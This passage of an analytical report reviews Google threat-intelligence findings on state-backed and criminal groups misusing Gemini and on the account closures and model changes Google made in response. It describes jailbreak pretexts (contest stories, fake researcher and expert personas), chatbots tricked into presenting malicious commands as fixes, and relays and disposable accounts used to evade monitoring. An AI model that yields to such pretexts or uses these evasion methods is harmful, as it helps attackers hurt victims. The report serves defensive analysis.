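| TEMP.Zagros (Iran) | Assets | Google also disrupted the group's wider campaign, helped by the server details the group had leaked to Gemini |
| Suspected China-nexus actor | Assets | None |
| UNC1069 (North Korea) | One account | GTIG also mentioned assets |
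| UNC4899 (North Korea) | Accounts | GTIG mentioned no resulting change to Gemini |
| APT42 (Iran) | Accounts | GTIG also mentioned assets |
| APT41 (China) | No specific closure | GTIG said only in general terms that Google disables bad actors' accounts and projects |
| APT28 (Russia) | Assets, according to Joyce's newsletter only | The group's malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, not Gemini |

Google did not define "assets", but a criminal case from February 2026 suggests what the word can cover. GTIG found that Xanthorox, a toolkit its sellers advertised as a custom AI, actually ran on commercial models including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and AI Studio projects behind it. AI Studio is a Google site where developers can get keys that let their own software call Gemini. A closure can therefore cut off a program as well as a person typing into the chatbot, but the group keeps any code or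 advice it already has.

The gap for APT41 may be an oversight in the write-up. Google would have little reason to leave a known hacking group's account open after publicly describing its activity, and three months later it did report a closure for activity likely tied to APT41.

The claim about APT28 is harder to make sense of. Joyce wrote that Google had disabled the group's assets and that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had strengthened its classifiers and "the model itself". But changing Gemini would not affect APT28's malware, which gets its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder on another company's platform. GTIG's report includes almost the same sentences in its passage on PROMPTFLUX, the experimental malware that did call Gemini, but not in its passage on APT28. Joyce may have applied them to the wrong case. Google could also have closed accounts that APT28 used for something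 else, but neither document mentions any.

### Changes to the classifiers and the model

Closing an account stops only one user, so GTIG also passes its findings to Google DeepMind, which adjusts the classifiers and Gemini to make the next attempt harder. GTIG did not describe the changes. DeepMind could, for example, use the contest player's prompts to train a classifier to recognise exploit requests presented as part of a contest, and train Gemini to decline them. Both changes would apply to a new account from its first prompt, even if Google did not know who was using it.

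In most cases, GTIG wrote that the changes were "enabling [Gemini] to refuse to assist with these types of attacks" in future. For the contest player, it made the slightly weaker claim that they were "helping" Gemini to deny assistance.

GTIG used the same passage for the suspected China-nexus actor, UNC1069, APT42 and the influence campaigns, although they wanted different things. Google can train Gemini to refuse to write code for stealing cryptocurrency, but it can hardly make it refuse to reschedule a meeting in Spanish or write a database query, because many customers ask for the same help. The changes therefore probably cover only some of what these groups wanted, and for the rest Google has to work out who is asking.

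In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described a clear case of this problem. HONESTCUE, a malware family that GTIG has not tied to any known group, sends Gemini a prompt to write a short program. The program downloads a file and runs it, as ordinary software updaters do. GTIG thought the prompt was unlikely to look malicious to anyone who did not know it came from malware.

### What Google left out

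Google did not say how many accounts it closed, when it closed them, or how long each group had been using Gemini before anyone noticed. Joyce came closest to giving a duration by saying that the contest player used its story for several weeks. Duration matters because an account closed on its second day may have produced a few translations, while one that lasts three months can support a whole campaign.

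Google also published no before-and-after test of refusals. It could run the contest player's prompts on the earlier and strengthened versions of Gemini and report the share that each refused. It would also need to test both versions on questions from real contestants, since a model that refused everyone would get a perfect score on the first test.

Attackers read these reports, so Google has a good reason to keep its detection signals private. The same risk is a weaker reason to withhold a refusal rate or the number of accounts it closed.

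### February 2026: familiar groups and a new pretext

GTIG's next edition, published on 12 February 2026, covers the last quarter of 2025 and again describes APT42's use of Gemini. The group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get that person to respond. It also looked up official email addresses and researched potential business partners to find a believable reason for making contact. Its more technical requests included debugging code for new malware and researching ways to exploit systems.

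GTIG also saw activity "likely associated" with APT41. The user gave Gemini the README pages of open-source tools, which explain what a tool does and how to use it, and asked for explanations and examples. Google disabled assets in both cases.

The quarter covered by the February edition began five weeks before the November report came out, and Google has not said when it closed the accounts in that report. Some of the activity in the February edition may therefore have taken place before those closures, perhaps even on the same accounts, so it does not establish that the closures failed.

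APT31, another Chinese group, used a new pretext, telling Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, an open-source tool that lets a language model operate security-testing programs. It then asked Gemini to analyse ways of running code on remote machines and getting past web firewalls, as well as the results of attempts to attack databases through websites. The targets were specific organisations in the US. A real researcher with the owners' permission might ask for all of this. GTIG did not say how much of it Gemini answered.

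Gemini refused when UNC795, another Chinese group, tried to create tools that broke Google's rules. Yet UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and develop technical capabilities. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* lists web shells and scanners for web servers among the tools the group developed. Gemini probably refused some requests and answered others, since the group would likely have stopped using it if it got nothing useful.

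The clearest reported failure of safeguards after the November report involved actors whom GTIG did not link to any government. In a campaign GTIG first saw in early December 2025, they got chatbots, including Gemini, to present a malicious command as the fix for a common computer problem, then sent victims links to the chats. GTIG wrote that the actors had bypassed safety guardrails. This trick differs from asking for an exploit under a false identity, so it is weak evidence of whether Google had fixed the problem with the contest story.

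The February report also gave better evidence of what groups did after prompting Gemini. UNC6418, which GTIG has not attributed to any known actor or country, used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, it targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. TEMP.Hex, a Chinese group, compiled information on people in Pakistan and on separatist organisations in several countries. GTIG did not see attacks that followed directly from this research, but the group soon ran a campaign that included similar targets in Pakistan.

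The UNC6418 link is much stronger because the accounts match. TEMP.Hex may have had a standing interest in Pakistan, which would explain both the questions and the attacks. Neither case shows that the attackers needed Gemini, since they might have found the same information with a search engine. GTIG still saw no breakthrough capability among state-backed groups.

### May 2026: expert personas and disposable accounts

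In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that UNC2814 had told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in C and C++ programs. UNC2814 combined these roles with invented scenarios to look for flaws in TP-Link router software and in programs that use a particular file-transfer protocol. GTIG called this "persona-driven jailbreaking". It published a sample prompt for finding flaws that let someone run code on a device without logging in, but did not say whether Gemini complied.

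Google already knew UNC2814 well. *UNC2814 “GRIDTIDE” Cyber-Espionage Campaign Against Global Telecoms*, an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, summarises the group's campaign against at least 53 organisations in 42 countries, including telecoms operators and government bodies. The group controlled its malware through Google Sheets. Aaj TV's *Google disrupts Chinese-linked hackers that attacked 53 groups globally* reports that Google disabled the accounts the hackers used for this. GTIG did not date the Gemini prompts, so it is unclear whether UNC2814 sent them before or after losing those accounts.

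The May report describes a specific shutdown for PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that uses Gemini to work out where to tap on an infected phone's screen, but none for UNC2814 or any other state-backed group. PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its Gemini keys remotely, without reinstalling the malware. GTIG took this as a sign that the developers expected defenders to block parts of their system.

Some Chinese groups were preparing for account closures too. UNC6201 tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts with AI services and immediately cancels them. The script is supposed to pass CAPTCHA and text-message checks automatically. UNC5673 used relay software that lets users share several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts through one service.

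Suppose a group sends its prompts through a relay with 50 accounts. If Google closes one, the relay can use the other 49 while a script registers a replacement, and the group may not notice. Each account also holds only part of the history that might expose the group.

The relay also makes it harder for Google to tell who is using an account, because Google may see the relay's server instead of one it knows from an earlier break-in. Several unrelated customers may also share the same accounts.

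GTIG suggested that AI companies analyse network data to recognise the relays. Google could then act against many accounts at once, but it might also cut off innocent people. In February, GTIG had noted that some services of this kind are popular with people facing censorship.

GTIG did not establish how well the method works. It described UNC6201's "attempted use" of the script and gave no number of accounts for either group. UNC5673 has "notable overlaps" with TEMP.Hex, whose assets Google had disabled by February. If the same people are behind both, they may have been replacing accounts that Google had closed, although GTIG did not say so.

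### September and November 2026: from prompts to agents

Google Threat Intelligence Group published another edition on 8 September 2026, covering the period since its May report. According to Ynetnews' *Google*, APT42, now called CALANQUE ION, had expanded its use of language models, including Gemini. The group used models to help develop attack infrastructure and to experiment with reverse-engineering software licensing systems, to try to get around corporate defences.

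This is better evidence than the February sighting because it comes long after the November 2025 closures. By then, Google had announced action against APT42's accounts or assets in two reports, and the group was still using Gemini.

Closures still have some value, since each one takes a working account away from the group, and Google did find APT42 again. But finding the group repeatedly could reflect good detection, easy access to new accounts, or both. If Google published how long each account lasted, readers could better judge which matters more.

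The September report mainly covered hackers' move from prompting chatbots to using agents. An agent can run a command, read the result and choose the next step itself, whereas a chatbot user has to run each command and report the result. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a China-linked group that asked Gemini for help designing an agent. It was meant to observe a target's network, decide what to do, and carry out tasks such as port scanning (checking which services a machine offers). Another China-linked group used several models while building an automated system for breaking in and continuing the attack once inside.

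These accounts describe groups designing or building tools, not successful break-ins. In May, GTIG had described a case closer to an attack, in which a suspected China-nexus actor used the agent tools Hexstrike and Strix against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike could switch between scanning tools based on its own reasoning. GTIG did not name the model behind Hexstrike or report that the actor broke into either target.

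The most complete example in Mitchell's account involved financially motivated criminals. After getting into a company's cloud systems, they used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The AI did the scanning and fixed problems along the way, with little manual input.

Some state-backed use is also moving out of Google's reach. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* that China-linked hackers run AI inside cloud systems they have broken into, which gives them free computing power and reduces outside monitoring. Ynetnews identifies the group as UNC6508 and says its models are open-source.

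Hackers can also get around closures by using stolen accounts, which come with an innocent person's history. Mitchell reports that underground demand for logins to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools has risen sharply, and that average prices more than doubled during 2026. Closures could also have raised prices by making accounts scarcer, but the increase in demand is enough to explain the rise.

Google again said it had acted, blocking the accounts and projects involved and using the findings to strengthen its safety filters, according to Ynetnews. Mitchell reports more narrowly that Google disrupted "several of the campaigns".

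On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published a further edition, subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that GTIG put the threat at "Stage 5", where AI models carry out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google also described attackers whose systems continuously scan software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes, and build an attack on that flaw without human help, which puts anyone slow to install the update at risk.

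Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said these attacks did not use "groundbreaking methods" but exploited unfixed problems much faster and at much greater scale. This is close to GTIG's conclusion in January 2025 that AI made attackers more productive without giving them new capabilities, although attackers can now automate far more of the work. Google's announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promotes a Gemini-based defence service alongside the findings. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of Google's slogan that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", though not of the individual cases.

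Faster attacks leave Google less time to stop them. If an agent can finish a theft in six hours, closing its account the next day does not help that victim. Google would have to detect the misuse within hours, or Gemini would have to refuse at the start, and Google has published no figures on how often either happens.
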